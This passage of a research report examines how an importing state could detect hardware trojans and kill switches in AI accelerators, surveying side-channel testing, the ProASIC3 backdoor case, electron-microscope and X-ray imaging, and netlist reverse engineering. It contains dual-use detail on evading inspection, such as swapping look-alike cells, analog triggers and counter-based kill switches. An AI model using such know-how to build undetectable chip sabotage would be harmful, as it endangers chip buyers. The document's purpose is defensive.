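More measurements shrink the second term but leave the first unchanged. If idle current varies between chips by 5%, σ_chip is 50 milliamperes, or 5,000 times the effect of the trojan. Averaging over many chips would reduce the first term too, but bringing 50 milliamperes down to 10 microamperes would take 25 million chips. The tester would also need a similarly large group of clean chips for comparison.

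Calibration like that of Aarestad and colleagues can remove variation shared across a chip or region, but not independent differences between neighboring gates. At four transistors to a gate, an H100 would have about 20 billion gates. If each gate's leakage varies by about as much as its average, the chip's total leakage varies by about the leakage of 141,000 gates (the square root of 20 billion). A trojan of a few hundred gates would be too small to distinguish from this variation, even if the tester corrected perfectly for everything else.

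Progress in chipmaking makes detection harder. UNM points out that as transistors shrink, variation grows and each component contributes a smaller part of the total signal.

### Recent results on real chips

*Programmable EM Sensor Array for Golden-Model Free Run-time Trojan Detection and Localization* (Wang, Panoff and colleagues, 2024) describes an electromagnetic sensor built into the chip itself. The test chip was an AES encryption chip of 28,806 standard cells, made with TSMC's 65 nm process. It contained four trojans, the smallest of which had 329 cells. The sensor is a grid of wires in the top two metal layers, with 1,296 switches that connect the wires into coils of different sizes and positions. The signal it picked up from the chip's activity was 112 times the noise level (41 decibels), compared with about 5 times for an external probe. The sensor detected and located all four trojans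 within 10 milliseconds, using fewer than ten measurements.

However, Wang and colleagues assume that every chip in a batch is infected and that the attacker must activate the trojan before anyone can detect it. Detecting a trojan within ten milliseconds might leave time to disconnect a machine before it leaks much data, but a kill switch would already have worked. The smallest trojan also took up 1.14% of the chip, which would be an enormous share of an accelerator. The designer has to build the sensor into the chip, and its switches take up an additional 5% of the chip's area.

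*PATCH-FFT* (Senevirathne and Rezaei, 2026) looked for dormant and active trojans in power recordings from a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic the customer configures after buying it. The FPGA ran AES encryption with eight different trojans designed to leak the key. The researchers converted each recording into its component frequencies and trained a neural network to tell clean recordings from infected ones. The network was right 89.56% of the time for dormant trojans and 92.31% for active ones.

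The results for dormant trojans ranged from 77.3% to 100%. The network did best on trojans with counters and other circuits that run even before the trigger occurs. These circuits produce sharp peaks at particular frequencies. It did worst on a trojan that only alters leakage current, which is closer to what a well-hidden kill switch might look like.

An importing state could not expect similar accuracy. The researchers trained a separate network for each trojan on examples of that trojan, and all the recordings for each trojan came from a single FPGA. The network may therefore have learned differences between recording sessions as well as differences the trojan caused. When the researchers added artificial chip-to-chip variation of 20%, accuracy on dormant trojans fell to 80.42%, compared with about 50% for guessing. They leave tests on purpose-built chips, and on trojans absent from the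 training data, to future work.

A careful attacker can also design a trojan to evade such measurements. Jin and Sullivan, in *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, built one that, while dormant, escaped detection by advanced side-channel fingerprinting.

### Working without a clean chip

Fingerprinting fails against an untrusted designer because the third step of Agrawal and colleagues' method checks the sample chips against the masks, which would contain the designer's trojan too. The inspector would accept infected samples as clean, and every other infected chip would match the fingerprint built from those samples.

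Several methods do without a golden reference, but they all compare the chip with something, and that choice determines what they miss.

| Compared with | Can reveal | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Other units in the shipment | A trojan in some of the units | Every unit has it |
| Other regions of the same chip | A trojan in one copy of a repeated block | Every copy has it, or the block has no copies |
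| The same chip at other times | A trojan that activates during monitoring | It stays dormant |
| A simulation of the design | A trojan that the foundry added | The design already contains it |
| Normal patterns of emission | A trojan that is always on and has an unusual signal | It is dormant or resembles ordinary circuits |

Backscattering is one of the more promising ways to compare chips with each other. *Creating a Backscattering Side Channel to Enable Detection of Dormant Hardware Trojans* (Nguyen, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes transmitting a radio signal at the chip and recording the reflection, which changes as the circuits inside switch. Even a trojan that draws very little current can affect the reflection. Wang and colleagues credit this line of work with a 100% detection rate from 100 measurements, achieved by software that sorts the reflected signals into groups. If every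 chip has the same trojan, though, the signals would all fall into one group and the comparison would not reveal it.

UNM describes a 2016 method by Ismari and colleagues that compares a chip's path delays with a simulation. It averages the delay of each path so that random differences cancel while the delay from a trojan remains. The method needs only one simulation for each test input, but the simulation must come from the design files, so the method detects only changes made in manufacture.

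Two 2026 papers, *Reference-Free Spectral Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Always-on Hardware Trojan Detection* and *Cross-Scale Persistence Analysis of EM Side-Channels for Reference-Free Detection*, describe methods that look for trojans in a chip's electromagnetic emissions without a clean chip for comparison. Both methods are limited to trojans that are always on. They could help detect a circuit that leaks data continuously, even if the designer put it in every unit, but they would not reveal a kill switch that waits for a command.

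### A trojan that is both small and well hidden

*An Extensible Framework* gives A2, a backdoor that Yang and colleagues presented in 2016, as a counterexample to the idea that testing and side-channel measurement cover each other's gaps. The reasoning behind that idea is that a trigger with few gates should be easy to activate by testing, while one complex enough to resist testing should need many gates and so affect the side channels.

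A2 is a trojan with an analog trigger, inserted into the finished layout of a processor. It escapes functional tests because ordinary use and testing are unlikely to activate the trigger, which is also small enough to escape side-channel measurement. An attacker can activate it by running an ordinary program with no special privileges, and then gain lasting control of the system.

Yang and colleagues designed A2 as an attack by a dishonest foundry. A dishonest designer has more freedom, so A2 may understate the threat to an importing state. An inspector could still look for such a circuit by imaging the silicon, but would have to image the whole chip unless they knew which area to suspect.

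### The ProASIC3 case

In 2012, two researchers tested and measured a commercial chip, the ProASIC3, and found an undocumented way into it. The American company Actel designed the chip, an FPGA, in 2002 and launched it in 2005, according to eeNews Europe's *microsemi tackles fpga security worries*. Microsemi, also American, took over Actel in 2010. Military and industrial customers used the chip partly because it was supposed to keep their designs secret. Actel stated in its documentation that nobody could read a customer's configuration from the chip through JTAG, the standard test port, or by any other method.

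Skorobogatov and Woods (2012), in *Breakthrough silicon scanning discovers backdoor in military chip*, studied programming files generated by Actel's design software to learn which commands the chip's test port normally receives. They then sent the chip other commands and checked how much data each one accepted. Many of these commands were connected to something inside the chip, including registers they could not overwrite.

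Next, the researchers recorded the chip's power draw while it carried out the commands. One unlisted function required a 128-bit key, and its designers had protected it unusually well against power analysis. With standard equipment, the researchers would have had to guess 32 consecutive bits correctly to see a difference of even 0.1 millivolts, and the noise was 1 millivolt. Averaging 1,024 traces reduced the noise to about 0.03 millivolts but took 15 seconds, so repeating this for 2³² guesses would have taken about 2,000 years.

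They then used a patented sensor from Quo Vadis Labs, the London company where Woods worked. The sensor compares each signal with the previous one in analog electronics and analyzes a bandwidth of 20 kilohertz instead of 200 megahertz. Electronic noise is proportional to the square root of the bandwidth, so the narrower bandwidth alone reduces noise by a factor of 100. With the sensor, they extracted the key in about a day. The key unlocked many of the undocumented functions, including reading out the customer's configuration. The whole scan took two weeks.

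The researchers could test the chip without a clean one for reference. They compared the chip's responses to different inputs, so variation between chips did not matter, and they checked its behavior against its documentation.

Microsemi responded on May 31, 2012, after a draft of the paper had leaked. Evertiq's *Microsemi refutes researcher claims* (2012) reports that the company denied designing any way around a customer's security settings into the chip. Microsemi said it could neither confirm nor deny the findings because the researchers had not given it the technical details or access to their equipment. It described the function as an internal facility for factory testing, disabled in all shipped devices. According to the statement in Schneier on Security's *Backdoor Found (Maybe) in Chinese-Made Military Silicon Chips* (2012), entering the facility on a customer's chip required that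 customer's passcode, and the highest security setting blocked it.

Skorobogatov and Woods replied that the key was the same in every ProASIC3 and in three related chip families. A customer's passcode protected the function only if the customer also set a special fuse, which Actel and Microsemi had not told customers about. Skorobogatov and Woods added that their sensor could extract the passcode too, and that an attacker could defeat the highest setting by deliberately causing faults in the chip.

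The two sides also disagreed about what to call the function. Skorobogatov and Woods called it a deliberate backdoor and pointed to traces of it in Actel's design software. Robert Graham (Errata Security, 2012) thought the company probably knew about the function and regarded it as a debugging feature. Actel might have bought a ready-made block for the test port that included it. In Errata Security's *Chinese/military backdoor* (2012), Graham criticized both sides. He argued that Microsemi had ignored the central point, that the researchers had read out data after the company assured customers this was impossible. He also argued that the researchers had no evidence that customers could not disable the function, and had played up links to China and the military.

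Many early readers concluded that a Chinese factory had inserted the backdoor. The researchers denied ever claiming this, and they named Actel's design team as the likely source in the University of Cambridge's *Research project*, Skorobogatov's log of the work. But a letter on Skorobogatov's page, *Latest news on my Hardware Security Research*, describes the target as an American military chip "manufactured in China". The letter also includes a request for further funding, so the researchers had an interest in making the discovery sound important.

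According to the same page, Microsemi later reviewed the findings and confirmed that the function was the factory test interface. The access therefore existed, and the documentation was wrong to rule it out. Because the access was undisclosed, it was a backdoor, whatever its purpose. The traces in Actel's software show that somebody designed it deliberately, but they are weak evidence of malice because a test interface would leave the same traces.

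This is an encouraging precedent for an importing state because outsiders found, without the designer's help, a function that the designer had put in the chip. Graham thought the important step was sending unexpected commands to the test port, not the new sensor. A state could likewise send unexpected commands to an accelerator's firmware, and to its test port if the manufacturer has left it working.

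The search gets much harder, though, when commands must be combined. A command register on a test port usually has between 4 and 32 bits. At a million trials a second, a tester could try every 32-bit command in 72 minutes. But Skorobogatov and Woods found that complex chips often need a series of commands mixed with data. Trying every pair of 32-bit commands at the same rate would take about 585,000 years. The search would also miss a kill switch that depends only on an internal counter, because no command triggers it.

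## Taking chips apart and imaging them

Microscope images show a chip's structure, so an inspector can find a trojan whether or not it is active. Imaging can also detect far smaller changes than side-channel measurement can. Researchers in Germany have found single altered cells on a chip with more than 900,000 cells. But the inspector destroys the chip in the process, so a buyer can image only a sample of a shipment.

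Engineers already take chips apart for commercial reasons. In *Patentstreit*, Von Rekowski (2026) describes how researchers at the Fraunhofer EMFT institute in Munich expose chips layer by layer and reconstruct the circuits to look for patent infringements and manipulation.

### From package to image

A chip's transistors form a thin layer on a slab of silicon, and the metal wiring that connects them is stacked in further layers on top. An inspector can delayer the chip from the front, imaging and removing the wiring one layer at a time. The inspector can also work from the back, removing the silicon until the transistors appear. Recovering the full circuit requires delayering, because the inspector needs to see the wiring. Working from the back is quicker if the aim is only to identify the standard cells, because one layer is enough to tell most of them apart.

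The silicon slab is hundreds of micrometers thick, but the layers of interest are only nanometers thick, so the last stage of removal needs great care. Al Hasan, Mostafiz and colleagues (2022) explain in *EVHA* that polishing is slower than milling, which leaves scratches, but produces the smooth surface that a microscope needs.

Puschner and colleagues worked from the back. Their procedure had six steps:

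1. Open the chip from below with a computer-controlled milling machine.
2. Dissolve the remaining silicon with choline hydroxide to expose the layer that contains the cells.
3. Image this layer with a scanning electron microscope (SEM), which sweeps a focused beam of electrons across the surface and records the electrons that come back.
4. Stitch the images together. Each image covers a small area and overlaps its neighbors by 10%, so software can use the shared strips to work out how they fit.
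5. Align the stitched picture with the layout, so that the outline of each cell in the layout falls on the image of that cell.
6. Cut out the image of every cell and check whether it matches the cell type in the layout.

Rotating and scaling the images is not enough to align them with the layout, because images taken from the back are mirrored and small stitching errors stretch the whole picture into a slight trapezoid. According to emsec's *ChipSuite*, the guide to the team's published software, the user marks the four corners of the chip, the software corrects the perspective, and the user then notes the remaining offsets on about every fifth image. The images and design files for the four chips in the study take up about 300 gigabytes.

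The comparison relies mainly on vias, the small metal plugs that connect transistors to the wiring above. Dense metal scatters electrons strongly, so vias appear as bright dots, and most types of cell have their own arrangement of dots. The researchers looked for added logic and replaced cells. Designers fill the gaps between working cells with filler cells, which contain almost nothing. If an image shows vias where the layout has a filler cell, someone may have added logic there. To find replaced cells, the software compared each working cell with another cell on the same chip that has the same label in the layout. Where this was not reliable enough, the researchers repeated the comparison using only the positions of the vias.

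Images from the back do not show the upper wiring, so they would look the same if an attacker left every cell in place and only rerouted a wire. An inspector could look for such a change by delayering the chip from the front, but Dorschel and colleagues point out that this exposes many different materials, which makes preparation harder and more expensive. The software would also have to trace the outlines of wires instead of comparing patterns of dots, and researchers are still working on doing that reliably.

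### Forty planted changes on four chips

Puschner and colleagues tested how well this procedure works as chips get denser. Thorben Moos, a member of the team, had designed several chips for his doctorate and had them manufactured, so the researchers had both the chips and their layouts. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, they could not alter the finished chips, so Moos altered the layouts instead. This makes no difference to the comparison, because a mismatch looks the same whether someone has changed the chip or the layout.

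Moos made ten changes to each layout, at random positions. Four of the changes involved filler cells and six involved working cells, and every replacement was the same size as the original (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, which describes their public dataset). The rest of the team then searched for the changes without knowing what or where they were.

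| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 453,850 | 571,060 | 917,819 | 1,467,851 |
| Area examined (mm²) | 2.089 | 1.848 | 1.052 | 0.962 |
| Added cells found | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Replaced cells found | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| False positives | 136 | 6 | 15 | 360 |
| Imaging time (hours) | 34 | 23 | 53 | 36 |
| Computing time (hours) | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

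The team found 37 of the 40 changes among 3.4 million cells. All three misses were replaced cells on the 28 nm chip.

The software also flagged 517 cells that nobody had changed, so only about one in 15 flagged cells had really been changed. A person can look through a few hundred images in a day, which makes the false positives less of a problem. Debris or dust caused 161 of them. On the 28 nm chip, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells.

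More importantly, the researchers found only three of the six replaced cells on the 28 nm chip. With so few cells, the result is consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. A trojan made of many cells would be easier to catch, since an inspector needs to notice only one of them. If each replaced cell had an independent 50% chance of escaping detection, a ten-cell trojan would go entirely unnoticed in about one in 1,000 inspections. But Moos placed his changes at random, while a real attacker would choose replacements that are hard to see.

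Imaging took about ten times as long as the computing. Walendy, e7p and Becker note in *Unlocking Hardware Security* that taking the images requires advanced laboratory equipment, but ordinary computers can analyze them. A state that wanted to inspect many chips would therefore mostly need microscopes and people who can prepare samples.

Puschner and colleagues conclude that the method can scale to large chips. Their evidence is limited, because the four areas they scanned add up to about 6 square millimeters, less than 1% of an H100's compute die. Scanning the 28 nm chip took about 37 hours per square millimeter. Al Hasan and colleagues aimed to scan a 22 nm chip measuring 4 by 4 millimeters in under a day. At the speed of the 28 nm scan, that would take 25 days. They proposed to save time by scanning the whole chip at low resolution, then rescanning areas of interest at high resolution.

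Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum suggested that the misses at 28 nm were partly due to image quality. Manufacturers sell electron microscopes designed for imaging chips, and a clean room would keep out dust. The researchers also expected better software to help.

### Cells that look alike

It remained unclear whether the images were too poor or the cells too similar. A better microscope can fix poor images, but if two cells with different functions really look the same, a sharper image of the same features will not help.

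Dorschel and colleagues reanalyzed the 2023 images to find out. They reduced each cell to the positions of its vias. For each type of cell, they lined up 50 examples from the chip and kept only the vias that appeared in most of them. This gave them a model of the cell type without the dust and noise, which rarely fall in the same place twice.

They then compared the models of every two cell types that had the same width but different functions. The similarity score is the share of vias that match:

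*S* = matching vias / all vias in the comparison.

Two vias match if the distance between them is less than half the minimum spacing between features on that chip. In one of the researchers' examples, 12 of 16 vias match, so the score *S* is 0.75. A score of 1 means the two patterns are the same.

They also changed the rule for flagging a cell as a possible trojan. The 2023 software flagged a cell if it looked different from others with the same label. The new software flags a cell if it matches another type in the library clearly better than the type given in the layout. A speck of dust makes a cell look less like every type, so it causes fewer false alarms under this rule.

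| | 90 nm | 65 nm | 40 nm | 28 nm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced cells found in 2023 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Replaced cells found in 2026 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| False positives in 2023 | 136 | 6 | 11 | 343 |
| False positives in 2026 | 30 | over 5,000 | 16 | 91 |
| Highest similarity score | 1 | 0.97 | 1 | 1 |
| Pairs with a score of 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 5 |

The new method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the team had missed at 28 nm, so the earlier misses were due to the old software rather than the images. On the 65 nm chip, however, the new method misclassified bright flaws in the images as vias and produced thousands of false positives. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods because the two tend to fail for different reasons.

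This result is good, but the test was not very strong. With no misses in 24 cells, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 12%. Moos and two other members of the 2023 team also worked on the new study, so it was probably not a blind search like the first one.

The similarity scores are less encouraging. At 28 nm, the researchers found five pairs of cell types with different functions but identical via patterns. The 90 nm and 40 nm libraries had one such pair each. The 65 nm library had none, but its most similar pair scored 0.97.

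In most of these pairs, one cell gives the opposite output to the other, so swapping them reverses a signal without moving any wires. An inverter turns a one into a zero and a zero into a one, while a buffer passes its input through unchanged. An XOR gate outputs a one if its two inputs differ, and an XNOR gate outputs a one if they are the same. In the 40 nm library's pair, one cell always outputs a one and the other always outputs a zero.

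For every cell in the most similar pairs, the researchers checked whether the software would detect a swap with the other member of the pair. At 90 nm, only the pair with identical vias was practically impossible to tell apart, and the software made almost no mistakes on the next nine. At 28 nm, it performed very badly on all five identical pairs and much better from the sixth onward. At 65 nm, it missed up to about a fifth of the swaps in eight of the ten most similar pairs, and about half in the other two.

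The nine cell types in the five identical pairs at 28 nm account for 9,631 cells, or 0.7% of the chip. An attacker would have thousands of places to make a swap, but an inspector would know which cells to examine by other means. Dorschel and colleagues expect delayering from the front to show differences in some pairs but little or nothing in a pair like XOR and XNOR, whose contacts are in identical places.

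Chips made at smaller nodes may be harder to check this way. The average similarity score was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 at 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues think the score rose because denser chips need more regular cells, and they predict that the trend will continue. If it does, the problem would be worse for an accelerator like the H100, which is made on a much more advanced process. But they examined only one 28 nm library and nothing newer, so this is an extrapolation.

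### A backdoor in a processor

Dorschel and colleagues used such cells to build a backdoor into the Ibex processor core. They made complete layouts of the processor with two of the dataset's cell libraries, one at 65 nm and one at 28 nm. They swapped three cells for near look-alikes in the 65 nm version and two cells for exact look-alikes in the 28 nm version. The modified processor treats every program as having the highest privilege level, so any program can read secret keys in protected memory or bypass the checks that keep altered firmware from running.

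The researchers confirmed this in a detailed simulation. They did not manufacture the altered processors, image them, or carry out an attack. They argue that the swaps would escape notice because the dataset already contains images from real chips of almost all the cells involved. The argument is reasonable, since an inspector would see the same patterns of vias. But it applies only to images of this quality and type, and the researchers acknowledge that other imaging methods might reveal the difference.

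Because the backdoor has no trigger, it is easier to find in other ways, such as running an ordinary program that requests protected data and seeing the request succeed. Dorschel and colleagues say that a version with a trigger would need many more swaps. A kill switch that waits for a date or a command also needs a trigger, so a foundry attacker could not easily build one by swapping two or three cells. Look-alike cells are more useful for permanently weakening a security check that nobody is likely to test.

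### Avoiding the look-alikes

The researchers propose that designers stop using cells that look identical to another cell. They redesigned the 28 nm processor without the nine cell types in the five identical pairs. The chip's area grew by 0.013%, its timing worsened by 0.047% and its power use rose by 0.022%. The excluded cells remain in the foundry's library, so a dishonest foundry could still insert one, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced.

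Designers have to check each library only once, and the check takes little work. For the 28 nm images, finding the vias took 20 hours on a laptop, building the models took two hours, and checking the models manually took another two to four. A designer with access to the library's drawings could skip the imaging. Dorschel and colleagues also call on companies that make cell libraries to give every type of cell a different pattern of vias.

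An importing state can't apply this remedy itself, but it could ask a seller to exclude look-alike cells from future designs, and the cost would be small. For chips it already owns, it could ask which cell library the designer used and check how many look-alikes the library contains. The state could then judge how much to trust an inspection that finds nothing.

### Changes in doping

A foundry can also alter a transistor without changing its shape. Manufacturers add small amounts of other elements to silicon, a process called doping, to control how each region conducts electricity. Becker and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013) that changing the doping can sabotage a circuit without moving any wire or via. They altered a random-number generator this way, and it still passed its own self-test. An inspector who compared its vias with the layout would find no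 mismatch.

Sugawara and colleagues replied in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014) that an electron microscope can reveal such changes. The inspector first removes the wiring above the contacts, the metal plugs that touch the transistors. The electron beam then charges the contacts. How easily the charge drains depends on the doping of the silicon underneath, so contacts above differently doped silicon appear brighter or darker.

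So a change in doping is detectable if the inspector looks for it. Dorschel and colleagues think the same kind of imaging might also separate some of their look-alike cells, but they expect that getting uniform images across an entire die would be costly and difficult. The cost depends on what the inspector is looking for. An inspector worried only about look-alike cells could examine the few thousand places where a swap is possible, but one worried about doping would have to consider every transistor on the chip, because a foundry could change the doping of any of them.

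*He-ion beam imaging for accurate hardware trojan detection* (2020) describes scanning the chip with helium ions instead of electrons. Metal connections just beneath the surface, which are invisible in ordinary SEM images, then appear bright. This could help an inspector tell whether a cell is connected to the rest of the circuit. An attacker might, for example, hide logic in what looks like an unconnected filler cell, or disable part of the circuit by putting a filler cell where there should be heavily doped silicon.

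### X-ray ptychography

X-rays pass through silicon and metal, so they can show all of a chip's layers without anyone removing them one by one. Ordinary X-ray machines can't resolve individual transistors, but ptychography, a technique that replaces a microscope's lens with computation, comes much closer.

The instrument aims a narrow X-ray beam at one spot on the sample, and a detector behind it records how the X-rays scatter. It then moves the beam by less than the beam's width, so that neighboring spots overlap, and records another pattern. A computer starts with a rough guess at the image and adjusts it until it fits all the patterns, including where they cover the same area. *Matching Trace Element Distribution to Mineralogical Phases in Ancient Biotechnology-Derived Metallic Salts* (2026), which uses the technique on a very different material, explains that the image is free of lens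 distortions because there is no lens after the sample. The image also shows how much each part of the sample delays the X-rays, which is proportional to its electron density. Metal wiring therefore stands out from the silicon and insulation around it.

A single scan gives a flat image in which the chip's layers overlap. To separate them, researchers scan the chip from many angles and combine the results into a three-dimensional model, much as a hospital CT scanner does.

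Three studies show how the technique has developed:

- In 2017, Holler and colleagues imaged parts of two chips, including an Intel processor, with a resolution of 14.6 nanometers. They had to cut out pillars of material about 10 micrometers wide.
- In 2019, Holler and colleagues used a different scanning geometry that works on flat chips, so they no longer needed to cut out a pillar. They reached 18.9 nanometers on a 16 nm chip, over an area about 40 micrometers across.
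- In 2024, Aidukas and colleagues reached about 4 nanometers on a commercial 7 nm chip, which was enough to study individual transistors. Their instrument recorded 14,000 resolution elements per second, where an element is the smallest volume it can distinguish.

At that speed, imaging a cube one micrometer on each side takes about 19 minutes. That is practical for examining a suspicious spot, but far too slow for searching an entire accelerator.

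The technique is only partly non-destructive, despite how researchers often describe it. *BeST* (2026) reports an experiment on a commercial 40 nm microcontroller at PETRA III, an X-ray source in Hamburg. The researchers thinned the chip from the back and exposed part of its die before taking measurements. A chip prepared like this is unlikely to go back into service, but its layers remain intact, so another laboratory could examine the same piece. That would be useful in a dispute between states, since delayering leaves the other side with only the inspector's images.

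Dorschel and colleagues note that X-ray imaging at this level of detail has so far required a synchrotron, a ring-shaped particle accelerator that produces very intense X-rays. Most companies can't get access to one on demand, but a large state may be able to. *Sub-8-nm resolution AKB-mirror-based hard X-ray ptychography via generalized Wirtinger projections* (2026) reports a resolution below 8 nanometers at HEPS, a new synchrotron near Beijing. The sample was a test chart of fine spokes, which is much easier to image than a chip with many layers. Still, the result suggests that China would not need foreign equipment to examine small pieces of an imported chip this way.

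### X-ray microscopes operated by AI

In October 2026, researchers at Argonne National Laboratory, near Chicago, reported using an AI agent to operate an X-ray microscope. Antipov (2026) writes in *ИИ впервые сел за пульт рентгеновского микроскопа* that they asked it in ordinary language to find the boundary between two areas of a chip. They started it deep inside one area, so they could not give it the coordinates in advance. The agent scanned a small patch, examined the image, chose a direction and moved on. When it reached the boundary, it switched to a more detailed scan.

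This was possible because an AI model called PtychoFM reconstructs images almost as fast as the microscope collects data, while conventional software can take hours or days. The agent could carry out low-risk operations alone, but it needed a person's approval for riskier ones and had to ask for help if it was unsure.

MoveTheNeedle.news' *How do you map a microchip in real time?* (2026) explains that visiting teams get strictly limited time at a synchrotron and often spend much of it looking for the feature they want to study. An agent that finds it sooner would let an inspector examine more suspicious spots in the same time. However, the experiment does not show that an agent can find a trojan, because the boundary was large and the agent had been told what to look for. A trojan could be anywhere and might look like any other circuit, so an inspector with no prior suspicion would still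 have to scan the whole chip.

### What the inspector needs from the seller

Puschner, Dorschel, Al Hasan and their colleagues all assume that the inspector has a trustworthy layout. The layout gives the position of every cell and groups the cells by type, so the software can identify which ones should look the same. Without it, the software couldn't flag a cell for having an unusual pattern of vias.

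The inspector may not need the complete layout, though. The design files that Puschner and colleagues published contain only each cell's outline and an anonymous label for its type. They leave out the wiring and cell names, but other researchers can still use them to repeat the search. Nvidia might be more willing to share a file like this than a full layout, which would reveal far more about how its chips work. The file would still reveal some information, since an inspector could work out many of the cell types from the images.

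Anonymous labels also weaken the inspection slightly. An inspector who does not know what a type of cell should look like can only compare each cell with others that have the same label. This works well for types that appear thousands of times, because an attacker is unlikely to have changed most of the copies. It does not work for a type that appears only once, as at least one did on the 28 nm chip. Dorschel and colleagues recommend that a person check rare cells by eye.

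A state that cannot get a layout could still compare images of its own chip with images of one sold elsewhere, as in earlier work that Dorschel and colleagues cite. This would pick up much smaller differences than comparing the chips' power use.

Comparing the chip with a layout or a second chip doesn't help an inspector find a kill switch that the designer put in. The images would still show the kill switch's transistors, but the inspector would have to recognize what they do.

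## Checking the design when the designer is not trusted

If the designer hides a function in a chip, it appears in both the chip and its layout, so comparing the two cannot reveal it. An importing state usually faces this problem because it buys finished products from the company that designed them. The designer could, for example, connect a 56-bit counter to a switch that stops the chip's clock when the counter fills, after about 2.3 years.

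To find such a kill switch, the state has to work out what the circuits do. It can reconstruct the design from images of the chip without the seller's help, or it can ask for the design files and review them.

### From images to a netlist

Recovering a circuit from a finished chip is called hardware reverse engineering. Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 papers on the subject and divide the route from chip to netlist into five stages:

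1. Prepare the samples. Analysts often sacrifice one chip by cutting straight through it, which shows the material and thickness of each layer. They then delayer others.
2. Image every layer. The electron microscope needs different detectors for different layers, because the one that best separates metal from insulation does not show the fine relief of the transistor gates.
3. Stitch the images and stack the layers, so that each via meets the right wire above and below.
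4. Label the features. Software marks the wires, vias and transistors, or matches parts of the image against a library of known cells. Analysts without a library can build one by looking for patterns that repeat.
5. Trace the wires from cell to cell and write out the netlist. If the software can't recognize whole cells, *CRESS* (2026) explains, analysts have to start from individual transistors and group them into gates.

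Mistakes at one stage carry over into the next. For example, uneven polishing can erase part of a wire. Karadağ and colleagues report that perfect results require several samples of the same chip. Recognition software tends to need new settings or retraining for each new chip, and they expect people to keep correcting its output by hand.

Software that correctly identified 99.999% of an H100's roughly 20 billion gates would still get 200,000 wrong. A kill switch of a few hundred gates could easily go unnoticed among those errors, and a single missed wire could make it look like unconnected spare logic.

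Researchers disagree about how mature this work is. In *LADA*, Xu and Pagliarini (2026) call the physical extraction of a netlist well established. That may be true of older chips, but little has been published on recent ones. Karadağ and colleagues found 40 papers that name a process node, and most deal with chips between 180 and 28 nm. Only four cover FinFETs, the fin-shaped transistors that manufacturers introduced around 2012 and that the H100 uses. None covers the gate-all-around transistors that followed.

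Commercial laboratories may be ahead of academic ones. Von Rekowski reports that Fraunhofer EMFT, a Munich institute that examines chips for patent disputes, reconstructs structures down to the nanometer range and converts its images into GDSII layout files. The institute offers to analyze both the layout and the functions of a chip (Fraunhofer, *Detecting Chip-Level IP Infringement*, 2026). But a patent dispute usually concerns one circuit, and the client knows what to look for, so success in such a case does not show that a laboratory could recover the design of an entire accelerator.

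State laboratories may have better methods that they keep secret, which makes it hard for anyone else to judge their results. Karadağ and colleagues point out that even a government agency cannot independently check what its contractors report, because the tools and data are proprietary. The public research is also hard to check. Karadağ's team could reproduce the key results of only seven of the 187 papers.

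### From a netlist to its purpose

A netlist shows which gates are connected, but not why. When it is recovered from images, it lacks the names, comments and separate modules of the designer's code. To restore this structure, analysts try to divide the gates into groups, identify what each group does (addition, for example), and work out how the groups combine into an algorithm. They then have to decide what the algorithm is for.

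Much of the research concerns the grouping step, which sorts flip-flops (one-bit storage elements) into registers that each hold a number. DANA, a tool published in 2020, groups flip-flops that share a clock signal or that receive data from and send data to the same neighbors. Xu and Pagliarini's LADA also uses each flip-flop's position on the chip, because design tools usually place the parts of a register close together. LADA runs as a plug-in for HAL, an open-source program for analyzing netlists.

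Xu and Pagliarini tested both tools on the nine designs used to develop DANA and on 60 others. They scored the groupings from 0 to 1 by how closely these matched the registers in the original code. They tested each design with and without clock gating, a common way to save power by stopping the clock to idle circuits.

| Average score | DANA | LADA |
|---|---|---|
| 9 designs, with clock gating | 0.858 | 0.951 |
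| 60 designs, with clock gating | 0.871 | 0.896 |
| 9 designs, without clock gating | 0.557 | 0.648 |
| 60 designs, without clock gating | 0.525 | 0.574 |

LADA took less than eight minutes on the slowest design. But both tools rely heavily on clock gating, which an untrusted designer can leave out of any block it wants to hide. The netlists also came straight from design software, so they contained none of the errors that imaging would add. Nearly all published algorithms assume an error-free netlist, according to Karadağ and colleagues.

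The largest of the nine designs was OpenTitan, an open-source security chip with 22,203 flip-flops. Xu and Pagliarini say their netlists have up to hundreds of thousands of gates, while an H100 has tens of thousands of times more. Repetition would help, since an analyst who understood one of the H100's 144 processor blocks could check that the others were copies. But one block could have up to 140 million gates, hundreds of times more than these designs. The circuits that manage the whole chip, which would be a natural place for a kill switch, are not repeated.

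Most of the work would remain even after a perfect grouping. An analyst who recovered the 56-bit counter would see a register that counts, and accelerators have many of those for measuring time and performance. To recognize it as part of a kill switch, the analyst would have to trace the counter's output to the clock and rule out an innocent reason for the connection. Karadağ and colleagues found that researchers have barely explored this last step and have proposed only manual analysis by experts.

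### Checking a disclosed design

A seller could spare the state much of this work by disclosing its design. Baker and colleagues discuss how an inspector might then verify hardware from an untrusted designer. Their proposal amounts to a chain of four checks:

1. The chip matches the layout. The inspector delayers and images a random sample of chips, or supervises their manufacture.
2. The layout matches the netlist, with no analog additions. This proviso matters because a trojan like A2, whose trigger is analog, need not appear in a list of logic gates.
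3. The netlist does what the hardware code describes.
4. The hardware code contains no backdoor.

The second check is much easier with a layout file than with images, because the file gives the exact position of every shape.

To check that the layout came from the disclosed code, the inspector could also rerun the seller's design tools on that code and compare the result with the layout. Baker and colleagues warn that this may not reproduce the layout even if the seller is honest. Design tools may be nondeterministic for efficiency, so the same input can produce different results. For instance, a program that places millions of cells may divide the job among many processors and accept the first arrangement that is good enough. A change in which processor finishes first could then move cells all over the chip. A mismatch would therefore not be evidence of tampering.

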